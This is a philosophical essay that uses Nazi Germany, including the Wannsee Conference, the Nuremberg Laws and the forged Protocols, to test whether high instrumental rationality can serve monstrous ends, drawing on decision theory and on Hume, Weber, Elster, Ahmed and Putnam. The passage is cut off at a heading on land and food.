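# Whether extreme instrumental rationality can serve monstrous values: Nazi ideology as a test case

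## The question, and the history needed to follow it

Nazi Germany was the dictatorship that Adolf Hitler led from 1933 to 1945. Its officials, soldiers and allies murdered six million Jews and millions of other people. Much of the work was planning, which included counting victims, arranging transport, drafting legal definitions and dividing responsibilities between ministries. People disagree about whether to call this planning rational. Many philosophers and economists call anyone rational who chooses means that serve their ends, so a competent planner of genocide could qualify. Others think monstrous goals rest on false beliefs or bad arguments, so someone who reasoned well enough would give them up.

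A meeting at Wannsee, a suburb of Berlin, shows why the question is hard to dismiss. On January 20, 1942, fifteen senior officials gathered in a villa there to coordinate what they called the "final solution of the Jewish question". They came from the police, the Nazi Party and several ministries, including those of justice, the interior and foreign affairs. Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the Security Police, hosted the meeting. The killing had already begun. German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of historical sources, dates the opening of the first annihilation camp, at Chełmno in occupied Poland, to December 1941. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportations, took the minutes and disguised the murders with euphemisms such as "evacuation to the East".

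In the minutes, which Israel's Holocaust memorial institution, Yad Vashem, provides in English as *Protocol of Conference*, most of the discussion concerned practical obstacles. Heydrich expected forced labour on roads to kill a large share of the deportees, and wanted "suitable treatment" for the survivors, since the hardiest might start a Jewish revival. An official from the state's economic plan objected that Jews in essential war industries could not leave until there were replacements. The Foreign Ministry's representative advised postponing the Nordic countries, where he foresaw difficulties and where few Jews lived anyway. Josef Bühler, who represented the German administration of central Poland, asked his colleagues to begin there because, he said, transport posed no great problem and most of the Jews there were unfit for work. Wilhelm Stuckart of the Interior Ministry complained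 that the proposed rules on mixed marriages would mean "endless administrative work" and suggested compulsory sterilisation. Heydrich planned to send decorated Jewish war veterans to a separate ghetto, partly to end the many requests for exemptions.

Eichmann had also prepared a table of the Jews of Europe, country by country, with a total of more than 11 million. It ran from 5 million in the Soviet Union down to 200 in Albania, and included England and Ireland, which Germany did not control. The exact-looking figures were "by no means accurate", according to *Statistics Catastrophe*, from the House of the Wannsee Conference memorial site. The minutes contain an admission that the foreign totals covered only Jews by religion, because several countries still lacked a racial definition. The planning was methodical, but some of the information behind it was poor, and any verdict on the planners'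 rationality has to treat the two separately.

### Means, ends and kinds of rationality

An end is something a person is trying to bring about, and a means is whatever helps to bring it about. Instrumental rationality is the skill of choosing means that serve one's ends well, given one's beliefs, whatever the ends are. In *Instrumental Rationality*, the philosopher Jonathan Way gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for them to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time around smokers, and irrational to do nothing. Way also points out that the natural-seeming idea that people ought to take the means to their ends runs into difficulty when the means would be wicked, because then people ought not to take them.

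Part of the difficulty is that the word "rational" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) separates the question of whether a person's beliefs, intentions and actions fit together from the question of what the person has reason to do. Its example is a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will start one. If he intends to press the button, his attitudes fit together perfectly. Theories that ground reasons in desires imply that he ought to press it, while theories that ground reasons in what is independently valuable presumably imply that he ought not to. People who disagree about whether the Nazis were rational may agree on every historical fact but be answering different questions.

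Epistemic rationality means forming and revising beliefs in proportion to the evidence. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a man who wants a gin and tonic pours from a bottle that he believes contains gin but that actually contains petrol. Given what he believes, his means fits his end. If the bottle had a gin label and no odd smell, his belief was also reasonable, though unlucky. If it reeked of petrol and he ignored the smell, he failed epistemically, though pouring still made sense given his mistaken belief. The two kinds of rationality support each other in practice. According to *The Need for Rationality in a Hostile World*, a review of Steven Pinker's book *Rationality*, people who want to fulfil their goals need to act on beliefs that reflect reality.

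Intelligence is a looser word. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses it for skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends, which is close to instrumental rationality. A driver shows intelligence in this sense when she hears of a closed road, guesses where the other traffic will go and finds a quicker way round. Psychologists more often mean the ability that intelligence tests measure. According to *The Need for Rationality in a Hostile World*, people with more of that ability tend to be more rational. One exception is myside bias, the habit of judging evidence by whether it favours one's own side, which the review reports is entirely uncorrelated with intelligence. For example, a brilliant lawyer may be no fairer than her neighbours when she reads about a scandal in her own party.

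The remaining distinction is between final and derived values. A final value is something a person wants for its own sake, and a derived value is something they want only because they believe it will serve a final value. In his essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines someone who wants to give penicillin to their sister, who has a deadly infection. If this person came to believe that penicillin would kill her, they would stop wanting to give it to her but would still want to save her just as much. Facts can therefore remove a derived value without changing the final value behind it.

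A person's "final" values are the things they want for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake". Someone can want a thing for its own sake even if it has no intrinsic value, so calling a value "final" does not imply that the thing they want is good.

It is often hard to tell which kind of value someone holds, even in your own case. Yudkowsky notes that English uses "want" for both. He adds that a person who wants to ban guns may need a moment to see that the wish depends on a belief about crime, and that the concern about crime depends on caring about human lives. It is similarly hard to tell whether a Nazi official who wanted Germany rid of Jews wanted it because he believed that they threatened the country, or would have gone on wanting it after learning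 that they did not.

### The regime, its doctrine and its victims

The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Third Reich* dates the regime from January 30, 1933, when Hitler became chancellor, to May 8, 1945, when Germany surrendered. The new government suspended basic civil rights within a month, after a fire in the parliament building that it falsely presented as the signal for a communist uprising. Within six months it had banned every other party or forced it to dissolve. When President Paul von Hindenburg died in August 1934, Hitler abolished the presidency and made himself Führer, or leader, with the final say in domestic and foreign policy. The leadership expected his subordinates to take initiative as well as obey, and an official who was sure he understood the regime's long-term goals could sometimes go around his own superior.

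Persecution of the Jews grew more radical over these twelve years. At first the regime pressed them to emigrate, and Heydrich told the Wannsee meeting that about 537,000 had left by the end of October 1941. By the time of that meeting, Heinrich Himmler, head of the SS and the police, had forbidden emigration, and the regime had turned to mass murder.

These policies rested on a theory of race. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Victims of the Nazi Era*, Hitler believed that race fixed a person's character and abilities, and that struggle between races explained all of human history. He and other Nazi leaders held that a person's worth came from belonging to a racial group, and that the group's ultimate purpose was to survive. To survive, they thought, a race had to keep itself "pure" and win land for a growing population. They placed Germans, as "Aryans", above all others, and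 believed that superior races had a right and a duty to subdue or even exterminate inferior ones. They considered Jews the chief enemy and claimed that Jews used capitalism, communism and parliamentary democracy to weaken their rivals. Hitler concluded that Germans had to expand and eliminate all such "threats" or face extinction.

The death tolls below come from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *How Many People did the Nazis Murder?* and cover killings by Germany, its allies and its collaborators.

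| Group | People murdered |
|---|---|
| Jews | 6 million |
| Soviet prisoners of war | around 3.3 million |
| Non-Jewish Poles | around 1.8 million |
| Serb civilians (victims of the Ustaša government of Croatia, a German ally) | more than 310,000 |
| Roma | at least 250,000, possibly as many as 500,000 |
| People with disabilities in institutions | 250,000 to 300,000, including at least 10,000 children |
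| German political opponents | tens of thousands |
| Germans in concentration camps as "professional criminals" and "asocials" | tens of thousands |
| Jehovah's Witnesses | about 1,700 |
| Men accused of homosexuality | hundreds, possibly thousands |
| Black people in Germany | unknown, perhaps hundreds |

About two in three European Jews died. The perpetrators killed about 2.7 million at five killing centres, which existed specifically to murder Jews with poison gas, and shot about 2 million more in over 1,500 cities, towns and villages across eastern Europe. Between 800,000 and 1 million died in ghettos and camps from hunger, disease and brutality, and at least 250,000 died in other violence, including riots, individual executions and forced marches. No single German document accounts for every death, so the museum's figures combine surviving German records with population studies from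 before and after the war, Jewish records and the papers of resistance groups. The totals for the killing centres are among the more reliable, because the perpetrators documented the transports and gassings there unusually well.

### Four claims that people run together

People use the Nazi case to argue for different claims. Some argue only that an agent can be highly rational and have monstrous ends. Others argue that the two often occur together. A more hopeful claim is that monstrous ends make an agent less successful. Some also hold that making an agent more rational makes it safer or more ethical, which matters a lot to anyone building capable AI systems. An argument for one of these claims seldom supports the others.

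One genuine example is enough to establish that monstrous ends and high rationality can coexist. For an example to be genuine, the ends must be monstrous in themselves, not just derived from a mistake about the facts, and the means must be well chosen, not just orderly. The kind of rationality also matters, since a superb planner with absurd beliefs would be an example of high instrumental rationality but would not refute anything that has been said about epistemic rationality. So does the choice of agent. Hitler, a single official at Wannsee and the German state as a whole might all deserve different verdicts, because ministries can each reason well and still work against one another.

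Philosophical argument also bears on whether extreme instrumental rationality and monstrous values can coexist. If a philosopher could show that monstrous ends always involve a contradiction, every apparent historical example of the two coexisting would have to be mistaken. Bostrom defends an opposing view, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could in principle have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He means this as a claim about what is possible, and says explicitly that it does not make it easy to give a very intelligent system whatever goal its designers choose.

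To estimate how often instrumental rationality and monstrous ends go together, one has to count the capable agents whose ends were decent or ordinary as well as those whose ends were monstrous. A single case is not enough to estimate that rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that history contained a thousand capable governments, each with an independent 50 percent chance of adopting monstrous ends. At least one would almost certainly do so. If the chance were only half a percent, the probability of at least one would still be 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99.3 percent. One can therefore learn almost nothing from a single case about which rate is correct, although the two differ by a factor of a hundred. The Nazi case is also a poor sample because people study it for its crimes. If it proved genuine, it could still refute a universal claim, such as the claim that highly rational agents never have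 monstrous ends.

Whether monstrous ends make an agent less successful depends first on what counts as success. The Nazi regime lasted twelve years and ended in total defeat, but it killed most of the Jews within its reach, which was one of its aims. Even if we agree on a measure of success, Germany's defeat has many possible causes. It would help to compare Nazi Germany with states that had similar resources but different ends, and to find records that tie particular losses to Nazi doctrine rather than to bad luck, stronger enemies or ordinary incompetence.

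The claim that more rationality makes an agent safer or more ethical is about the effect of a change, so a single rational villain provides little evidence about it, since he might have done even worse with less reason. Better evidence would come from following agents as their reasoning improves, such as people before and after an education, or successive AI models in the same tests of conduct. The kind of improvement would also matter. Better beliefs could remove a harmful goal that rested on an error, while better planning in the service of a harmful final value could simply produce more harm. An agent can also become safer without becoming more ethical. A burglar who learns that a house has an alarm will leave it alone, which makes his neighbours safer without making him more honest.

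## What instrumental rationality requires and what it leaves open

### Means and ends in Hume, Weber and Russell

People usually trace the idea that reason picks means, not ends, to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) he wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions", and by passions he meant desires as well as emotions. Hume allowed that people may call a passion unreasonable if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, such as a burglar in an empty house, or if the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Strictly, he thought, the fault in both cases lay in the person's judgement. Without such a mistake, he saw nothing contrary to reason even in preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. He was not recommending that preference. He thought moral judgements came from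 feeling, so he could find a preference horrible without finding it contrary to reason.

Even if reason is the slave of the passions, as Hume held, instrumental rationality still constrains what a person should believe. The social theorist Jon Elster, in a chapter of Turner's *The Cambridge Companion to Weber* (2000), points out that even a slave needs some independence to serve his master well, so wishful thinking serves a person's desires badly.

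Elster's chapter is mainly about the German sociologist Max Weber, who distinguished two kinds of rational action. In purposive (*zweckrational*) action, a person uses expectations about how things and other people will behave to pursue ends that he has calculated. In value-rational (*wertrational*) action, a person acts from a conscious belief that some kind of conduct is valuable for its own sake, whatever its prospects of success. A pacifist who refuses to fight, knowing that the refusal will change nothing, is acting value-rationally. Calling an action value-rational does not mean endorsing the value. Elster's own example is revenge in feuding societies, where an avenger can have an unconditional duty to kill and still use great tactical skill in deciding how to do it.

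Weber also called institutions rational, for instance when a bureaucracy applies general rules or systematically pursues a public purpose. Elster warns against attributing an institution's rationality to the people who work there. An official may serve the state's purposes out of duty or to advance his career, without sharing them. A ministry could therefore have been an efficient instrument of genocide even if many of its staff mostly wanted promotion.

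The British philosopher Bertrand Russell gave perhaps the bluntest version of Hume's view. In *Human Society in Ethics and Politics* (1954), he defined reason as choosing the right means to an end one wishes to achieve, and added that it had nothing to do with choosing the end. He still had strong moral opinions. *Are People Rational?*, a paper on his view of human reason, quotes a 1910 pamphlet in which he argued for votes for women. He wrote that imposing a special disability on one class of people was an evil in itself and was also likely to cause resentment and arrogance. By his later definition, reason can test the prediction about resentment and arrogance, but it cannot establish that imposing the disability is evil in itself.

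If all rationality is instrumental, and acting morally would not serve someone's ends, then that person can refuse to act morally without being irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a threat to the "rational authority" of morality.

### The axioms and a change of labels

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory of means and ends a mathematical form. They considered an agent who chooses between lotteries, where a lottery is any set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The notation L ≽ M means that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as M, L ≻ M that it strictly prefers L, and L ~ M that it is indifferent. The lottery pL + (1 − p)N gives L with probability p and N otherwise. In their usual modern form, the axioms are as follows.

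- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all L and M, L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- Transitivity: the comparisons do not go round in circles. If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: some gamble between a better and a worse lottery is exactly as good as one that lies between them. If L ≽ M ≽ N, there is a probability p such that M ~ pL + (1 − p)N.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change their order. For every N and every p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

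Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy these conditions, one can give each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. As with temperature scales, the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary.

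Utility in this sense is distinct from pleasure, money and moral goodness. The psychologist Keith Stanovich explains in Quillette's *Are Trump Voters Irrational?* (2017) that decision theory is neutral about what a person may want. He uses this to defend voters who put their values ahead of their incomes, and notes that a goal need not be selfish or material. Decision theory is equally neutral about much worse goals. Two imaginary governors who each face three possible outcomes illustrate this.

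| Utility | First governor | Second governor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the villagers get a vaccine | Soldiers murder all the villagers |
| 0.6 | Half the villagers get it | Soldiers drive the villagers out |
| 0 | No villager gets it | The villagers live in peace |

Suppose the first governor can have the middle outcome for certain, or try a riskier programme with a 70 percent chance of the top outcome and a 30 percent chance of the bottom one. The risky programme has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, which is higher than the middle outcome's 0.6, so he should take it. The second governor should reason the same way about a plan with a 70 percent chance of killing everyone.

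Both men's preferences satisfy all four axioms, and the arithmetic that shows this does not depend on what the outcomes are. Their preferences are complete because every lottery over the three outcomes has an expected utility, and any two numbers can be compared. They are transitive because "at least as large as" is transitive. The middle outcome is exactly as good as a 60 percent chance of the top one and a 40 percent chance of the bottom one, as continuity requires, and a similar probability exists for any other lottery that lies between two others. To check independence, suppose whichever plan the governor picks has a 50 percent chance of being cancelled, which would leave him with the bottom outcome. The risky plan is then worth 0.35 and the safe one 0.30, so he still prefers the risky one. Mixing any two lotteries with a third in the same proportion multiplies the gap between their expected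 utilities by p, which cannot reverse their order.

A murderer can violate the axioms. He might prefer murdering the villagers to driving them out, driving them out to leaving them in peace, and leaving them in peace to murdering them. These preferences are circular, so they are not transitive. He could make them transitive by reversing any one of the three, but reversing the last would give him the second governor's ranking. Becoming consistent could therefore move him towards murder as easily as away from it.

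Some zealots would fail the test for a different reason. Elster suggests representing value-rational people as giving one value absolute priority, so that no amount of other goods can make up for any loss of it. Suppose a man always prefers doing his sacred duty to neglecting it, and cares about money only when the duty is equally safe either way. For him, doing the duty and being paid is best, doing it unpaid is second, and being paid for neglecting it is worst. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst outcomes that he likes exactly as much as doing the duty unpaid. No such gamble exists, because he prefers the unpaid duty to any gamble that risks neglecting it.

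Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, quotes Elster's remark that continuity "cannot be part of rationality", and adds that completeness does not seem to be part of it either. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require both. If Elster and Mongin are right, the axioms are stricter than rationality, and someone can violate them without being irrational. Even so, the axioms do not rule out any atrocity.

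The relabelling is an argument about consistency. It does not show that any real person has had the second governor's preferences, or how someone might come to have them.

### What a false belief changes

A mistake about the facts can make an act wrong by the agent's own standards. Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, an act gains an agent 10 units of utility if some premise is true and loses him 5 if it is false. If he assigns the premise probability p, the act's expected value is 10p − 5(1 − p), or 15p − 5.

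A farmer is deciding whether to slaughter cattle that may carry a dangerous infection. If they are infected, slaughtering them saves the neighbouring herds, and if they are healthy, he loses them for nothing. In an illustrative case, slaughter has an expected value of 8.5 if his credence that they are infected is 0.9, so he should go ahead. At a credence of 0.1, the expected value is −3.5, so he should not. His preferences are the same in both cases. If a test would have lowered his credence from 0.9 to 0.1, the slaughter was a mistake that he would acknowledge himself.

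In this example the act stops being worthwhile when the credence falls below one third. If the gain were 1,000 instead of 10, that threshold would fall to about half a percent. Ordinary doubt may therefore do little to deter someone who thinks he faces a mortal enemy, since even a small remaining suspicion can make drastic action look worthwhile.

It also matters whether the agent wants the act for its own sake. Suppose it gives him a further v units whether or not the premise is true. Its expected value becomes 15p − 5 + v. If v is 2, the agent will still give up the act once his credence falls below 0.2. If v is 6, the act is worth at least 1 even when he is certain that the premise is false. In the first case better information can stop him, and in the second it cannot. (All these numbers are invented, and nobody can read v off a historical document.)

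IWP Books' *An Exercise for Sharpening One's Thinking* (2022) applies a similar distinction to Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Hitler drew a boundary around the people whose welfare counted, his "we", and defended it with dubious claims about genetic differences. Correcting those claims would still leave a conflict with anyone who drew the boundary more widely, and there is no obvious way to resolve that conflict with better facts or better reasoning. In the farmer's sum, the genetic claims affect p, while the choice of whose welfare counts helps determine the utilities.

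Elster describes a man who wants to kill someone and believes that the best way is to stick a pin in a doll of his victim. On the weakest definition of rationality, the man acts rationally when he does so. Elster finds this unsatisfactory, but he blames the man's transparently ill-founded beliefs and not his wish to kill, which "may be immoral, but that is another matter". He therefore also requires that the agent's beliefs fit the information available to him and that he put a sensible amount of effort into gathering information. Under these requirements, the man with the doll is irrational, but a murderer who uses a gun may still be rational.

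### Thin and broad theories

Elster named the two standards in *Rationality* (2016), the opening chapter of his book *Sour Grapes*, first published in 1983. His thin theory defines rationality as consistency. A person's beliefs must be consistent with one another, as must their desires, and the action must fit both. The broad theory also tests the beliefs and desires themselves. The available evidence must support the beliefs. Desires are harder to test, and Elster proposes autonomy, meaning roughly that the desire is the person's own and not the product of a process that bypassed their judgement. The book's title refers to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The fox's desire has adjusted to what is possible without his choosing to change it.

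The best-known complaint against thin theories, which people associate with Stanovich and the psychologist Robyn Dawes, is that they could require us to call Hitler rational as long as his choices were consistent with his aims. This objection would be devastating if "rational" were a form of praise, but defenders of the thin theory can reply that it is not, and that they can still condemn Hitler in other terms. *Many faces of rationality*, a paper on decisions in medicine, describes thin theories as ones on which "any goal is as good as any other". This makes them sound more permissive than they need to be. A thin theory does not evaluate goals, so it does not imply that they are all equally good.

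Writers also define the thin theory of rationality differently. Progress Focused's *A Plea for Broad Rationality*, a blog post about Stanovich's work, includes epistemic rationality in it, so a thinly rational person must have accurate beliefs as well as effective plans. Elster's version requires only that the beliefs be consistent. If Hitler held absurd beliefs about Jews against the evidence, he fails the blog post's standard regardless of his goals. He might still meet Elster's if his beliefs, desires and actions were consistent with one another, which is a question about the historical record.

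The blog post illustrates broad rationality with a politician who spreads fear to replace a democracy with a dictatorship. It argues that he is rational in the thin sense but that his goal is unwise, because dictatorships are worse for human flourishing and often end terribly for the dictators. If he wants to survive, the danger to dictators is a reason against his plan even in the thin sense, because the plan threatens something he already cares about. The harm to human flourishing gives him a reason only if he cares about other people's flourishing, or if there is some further argument that he ought to.

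Elster's own broad theory does not supply that argument. Mongin quotes him as saying that for desires "the requirement of consistency is too weak, that of ethical goodness too strong". Autonomy is meant to lie between the two, and it concerns how a person came to have a desire. A test of autonomy might count against the racial hatred of a boy who absorbed it at school and never had a chance to examine it, but not obviously against that of an educated adult who examined the doctrine at length and embraced it. The test could even count against kindness, if someone's upbringing had instilled it in the same unreflective way.

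### Ahmed's test: could the person be talked out of it?

In *Rational choice*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed looks for a definition of irrationality under which irrational people have a reason to change, one they could recognise themselves if they were intelligent enough. He takes up a suggestion from the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa that behaviour is irrational if one can hope to change it by explaining decision theory to the person, and rational if the person would continue it after the explanation.

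Ahmed turns this into a condition on sequences of choices. Let T be such a sequence and T\* the set of outcomes it could lead to. C(T\*) is the set of outcomes that a person would accept if he could pick directly from T\*. C\*(T) is the set of outcomes that he might reach by choosing step by step. He is rational if and only if C\*(T) ⊆ C(T\*) for every such sequence, which means that his choices never lead to an outcome he would have rejected at the start.

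Ahmed gives the example of a guest who would choose exactly one glass of wine from the options of none, one and two, but who always takes two when the choice is between one and two. At a party the host offers him one glass and, if he accepts, will offer him a second, so he will end up with either none or two. Better reasoning about means cannot help him, because the problem is how he chooses between the final outcomes. If he can foresee this, he will want the host to hold him to one glass. In this way Ahmed's definition constrains ends, although he calls the constraint weak.

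The constraint applies to the pattern of choices, whatever the outcomes. It would apply equally to a militia leader who wants to burn exactly one village but, like the guest with the wine, can never resist a second. Ahmed could show the leader that he is defeating his own purposes. The leader might respond by ordering his men to stop him after the first village, or by deciding that he wanted to burn two all along. A leader who wants to burn both from the start, and does so, has made no such error.

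Ahmed's test is less strict than the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in one respect. He argues that a person may rationally prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. The murderer with circular preferences could therefore pass too, for example if he would accept any of the three outcomes when offered all three.

Ahmed claims only that nobody could argue a rational person out of their choices "without additional resources", and his main definition covers only cases where the person has no relevant uncertainty about what their choices will lead to. A new fact could still change what someone does, as it did with the farmer. Ahmed also says that he is working out the consequences of one view of rationality, not defending it against rivals. Someone who thinks that a person can have a reason to stop killing even if no argument would move him will reject that view.

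### Putnam on the values inside means-end reasoning

In *Rationality in Decision Theory and in Ethics*, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked the assumption that judging means is more scientific than judging ends. He began with completeness and the treatment of indifference. Decision theorists assume that if x is preferred to y, and y is preferred to z, then x is preferred to z. Putnam did not object to that. They also assume that if x is not preferred to y, and y is not preferred to z, then x is not preferred to z.

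Putnam's counterexample is a man torn between a life of sensual pleasure and a life of religious self-denial. If he chooses pleasure, he would rather have a responsive lover (x) than an unresponsive one (y). But he cannot rank either life of pleasure against the religious life (z). So he does not prefer x to z or z to y, yet he prefers x to y, which violates the second assumption.

A decision theorist can argue that this man is irrational. He prefers x to y, but he does not prefer x to z or z to y. He therefore cannot complain if someone replaces his x with z and then replaces z with y, even though he ends up with something he wanted less than x. Putnam answers that this argument treats ways of life as goods that someone else may hand out. The man cares about making the choice himself, as part of deciding who he is to be, and each swap takes that choice away from him. One could object that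 a perfectly rational person would already have settled all such questions, but Putnam thinks that such a person would have stopped growing.

If Putnam is right, rationality requires less than the axioms do, so it permits more sets of preferences, including those of a man torn between joining a monastery and joining a death squad.

Putnam's other argument uses a puzzle from the earlier American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. You must draw one card from a shuffled pack of 25, one of which is special, and you choose between two arrangements. Under arrangement A, the special card brings everlasting woe and any other card brings eternal happiness. Under arrangement B, it is the other way round. Everyone would choose A, which gives a 24 in 25 chance of happiness, and Peirce asked why. The usual answer is that following the probabilities brings more successes in the long run, but there is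 no long run when you draw only once. Saying that happiness is more likely this time only repeats the advice to go by what is likely. Peirce answered that a rational person identifies with an endless community of people, who would do well by following the rule. Putnam found it incredible that anyone facing torture would choose A out of concern for others.

The axioms do not remove the puzzle. Independence implies that if you prefer happiness to woe, you should prefer the larger chance of happiness, and so choose A. But this leaves open why anybody should obey independence in a single, unrepeatable case. Putnam concludes that we have a basic obligation to be reasonable, which we cannot derive from anything further. He thinks ethics is in the same position. He is sure that a person with a sense of human brotherhood is better than one without it, but he does not know how he knows this.

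A follower of Hume might answer that choosing the likelier route to happiness is part of wanting it, so no separate value is involved. I think this reply has some force against Putnam, but it doesn't explain why wanting something should commit a person to one particular way of handling risk.

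## The premises of Nazi doctrine and the science offered for them

Nazi leaders presented their programme as following from the facts of biology and history. Written out as an argument, it has five main premises, most of which contain a testable claim.

| Premise | Factual part | Evaluative part |
|---|---|---|
| Races are biological units of unequal worth | Humanity divides into distinct races, and heredity fixes each one's character and abilities | Some races are worth more than others |
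| A Jewish conspiracy directs Germany's enemies | All of it | None |
| A people must seize land or starve | Germany cannot feed itself from its own soil or by trade | Germans may take other people's land to avoid hunger |
| Mental illness and "asociality" are inherited and spreading | Nearly all of it, though "asocial" already expresses disapproval | The disapproval |
| The survival of the racial community outranks every other good | None | All of it |

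No policy follows from the factual claims alone. Someone who believed that Germany could not feed its people, but who cared equally about Germans and Ukrainians, might have wanted both to share the shortage. Only someone who put the German racial community above everything would conclude that Germany should take the Ukrainians' land. Even that ranking leads to a policy only when combined with factual claims about what threatens the community.

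Nazi statements often combined a factual claim and a goal in the same sentence. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, in *The Nazi Doctors* (1986), quotes the lawmakers of 1935 on their motives. They professed to know that the German people could not continue to exist without pure blood, which is a claim about biology, and said they were determined to make the nation secure for all time, which is a goal.

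The idea that the racial community ranks above the individual predates the Nazi regime. In 1920 the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche and the lawyer Karl Binding published a book on the destruction of "lives not worth living". *Biological Psychiatry and the Mass Murder of 'Schizophrenics'* (Read and Masson, 2022) quotes a passage that describes asylum patients as "ballast lives" and calls killing them humane. No measurement, even an accurate figure for what these patients cost the state, could establish that their lives were ballast.

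### Race without a definition

The idea that heredity explains social rank came from respected scientists. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", studied the British upper classes and concluded that they owed their position to superior heredity, according to *Kallmann Syndrome*, an article on one of the German eugenicists. The zoologist Ernst Haeckel held that people inherit the soul as they do skin and hair colour. Between the wars, the best-known German writer on race was Hans F. K. Günther, who sorted Europeans into types by head shape, build and colouring and attributed a temperament to each. Günther considered both the Germans and the Jews to be mixtures of several races, which was hard to reconcile with talk of pure German blood. *Rassenwahn*, a book chapter on Nazi race theory, describes him and his colleagues as vague and poorly trained. They never settled what "race" or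 "blood" meant, but the bureaucracy took their work seriously.

Good evidence against such typologies already existed. In the 1870s the pathologist Rudolf Virchow organised a survey of the colouring of nearly seven million German schoolchildren. Only about a third had the fair hair and blue eyes of the supposed Germanic type, and about one in nine of the Jewish children had them too. In 1911 the anthropologist Franz Boas reported on roughly 18,000 immigrants and their children in New York. Head shape was supposed to be among the most stable marks of race, but it differed between European-born and American-born children of the same immigrant groups. Elazar Barkan's *The Retreat of Scientific Racism* (1992) traces how racial typology lost the support of many British and American scientists between the wars. Barkan attributes the change to their politics and backgrounds as well as to the evidence.

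Blood groups seemed to offer a more exact test of race, but they could not reveal a person's ancestry because the same groups turned up everywhere. *Blood Purity* (Thadeusz, 2013) recounts how Ludwik and Hanna Hirszfeld surveyed soldiers of many nationalities in northern Greece during the First World War. They found that the proportions of the blood groups varied between peoples. Newspapers also promoted a chemical colour test for race by the researcher E. O. Manoiloff, but neither doctors nor the Nazi authorities adopted it.

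### How the Nuremberg Laws identified a Jew

On September 15, 1935, the regime passed two laws that stripped Jews of citizenship and prohibited them from marrying non-Jews. Neither law defined a Jew, as the University of Oregon's *The Nürnberg Race Laws* points out, and officials took another two months to produce a definition. The decree of November 14, which appears in German History in Documents and Images' *The Reich Citizenship Law (September 15, 1935) and the First Regulation*, classed anyone with at least three grandparents who were "fully Jewish by race" as a Jew. A grandparent counted as fully Jewish if he or she had belonged to the Jewish religious community.

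For people with two such grandparents, the decree relied on religion and marriage again. They counted as Jews if, when the law was issued or later, they belonged to the Jewish religious community or were married to a Jew. They also counted as Jews if they were born of a marriage with a Jew that took place after the new marriage law, or to a Jewish parent outside marriage after July 1936. Otherwise they were *Mischlinge*, people of "mixed Jewish blood", as were people with one Jewish grandparent.

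Under Nazi law, two brothers with the same four grandparents could belong to different "races" because one of them had married a Jewish woman. A grandparent who had converted from Lutheranism to Judaism in 1860 counted as fully Jewish by race. A man whose four grandparents had all been baptised as infants and had never joined a Jewish congregation did not count as a Jew, even if all his earlier ancestors had been Jewish. Hitler could also grant people exemptions, even though their ancestry had not changed.

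The legal definition of a Jew also changed. *Mischling Test* describes a decree of April 1933 under which a single parent or grandparent "of the Jewish faith" had been enough to remove someone from the civil service. Germans who wanted to join the Party or practise law or medicine had to document their descent. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, they used birth and marriage certificates and their ancestors' baptism records. Baptism records show a family's religious practice and contain no biological information. The ministries would have had little need for these documents if a laboratory could have detected Jewish "blood".

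Officials could apply the definition, but it classified people by whether their grandparents had belonged to a Jewish congregation. Any figure about Jews "by race" therefore could not support the theory that a distinct biological race existed.

### The alleged conspiracy

Nazi writers blamed Jews for Germany's defeat in 1918, for the Russian Revolution and for international finance. Their most famous evidence was *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a text from tsarist Russia that purported to record Jewish leaders planning to rule the world. Alfred Rosenberg, later one of the Party's chief ideologues, published a commentary on it in 1923.

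By then Philip Graves, a correspondent for the London *Times*, had exposed the *Protocols* as a forgery. In August 1921 he printed passages from it beside passages from an 1864 French satire by Maurice Joly, from which the forger had copied at length. Joly's satire was aimed at Napoleon III and had nothing to do with Jews.

Hitler wrote in *Mein Kampf* that the *Frankfurter Zeitung*, a liberal newspaper, kept calling the *Protocols* a forgery, and he took this as the best proof that they were genuine. This is a mistake about evidence. Suppose someone thinks it 50 percent likely that the *Protocols* are genuine and does not yet know whether the newspaper will dispute them. If a denial would raise that figure to 70 percent, silence must lower it below 50, because the current figure must be an average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who would count both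 denial and silence as confirmation is not responding to evidence.

Nazi doctrine held that Jews were conspiring together, though they made up less than one percent of Germany's population and disagreed about politics as other Germans did. It explained this disagreement by claiming that Jewish capitalists and Jewish communists were secret partners, so even open conflict between them could count as part of the plan. Some individual claims could be checked. In 1916, after antisemites had accused Jews of avoiding the front, the army counted its Jewish soldiers but did not publish the results.

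### Land and food

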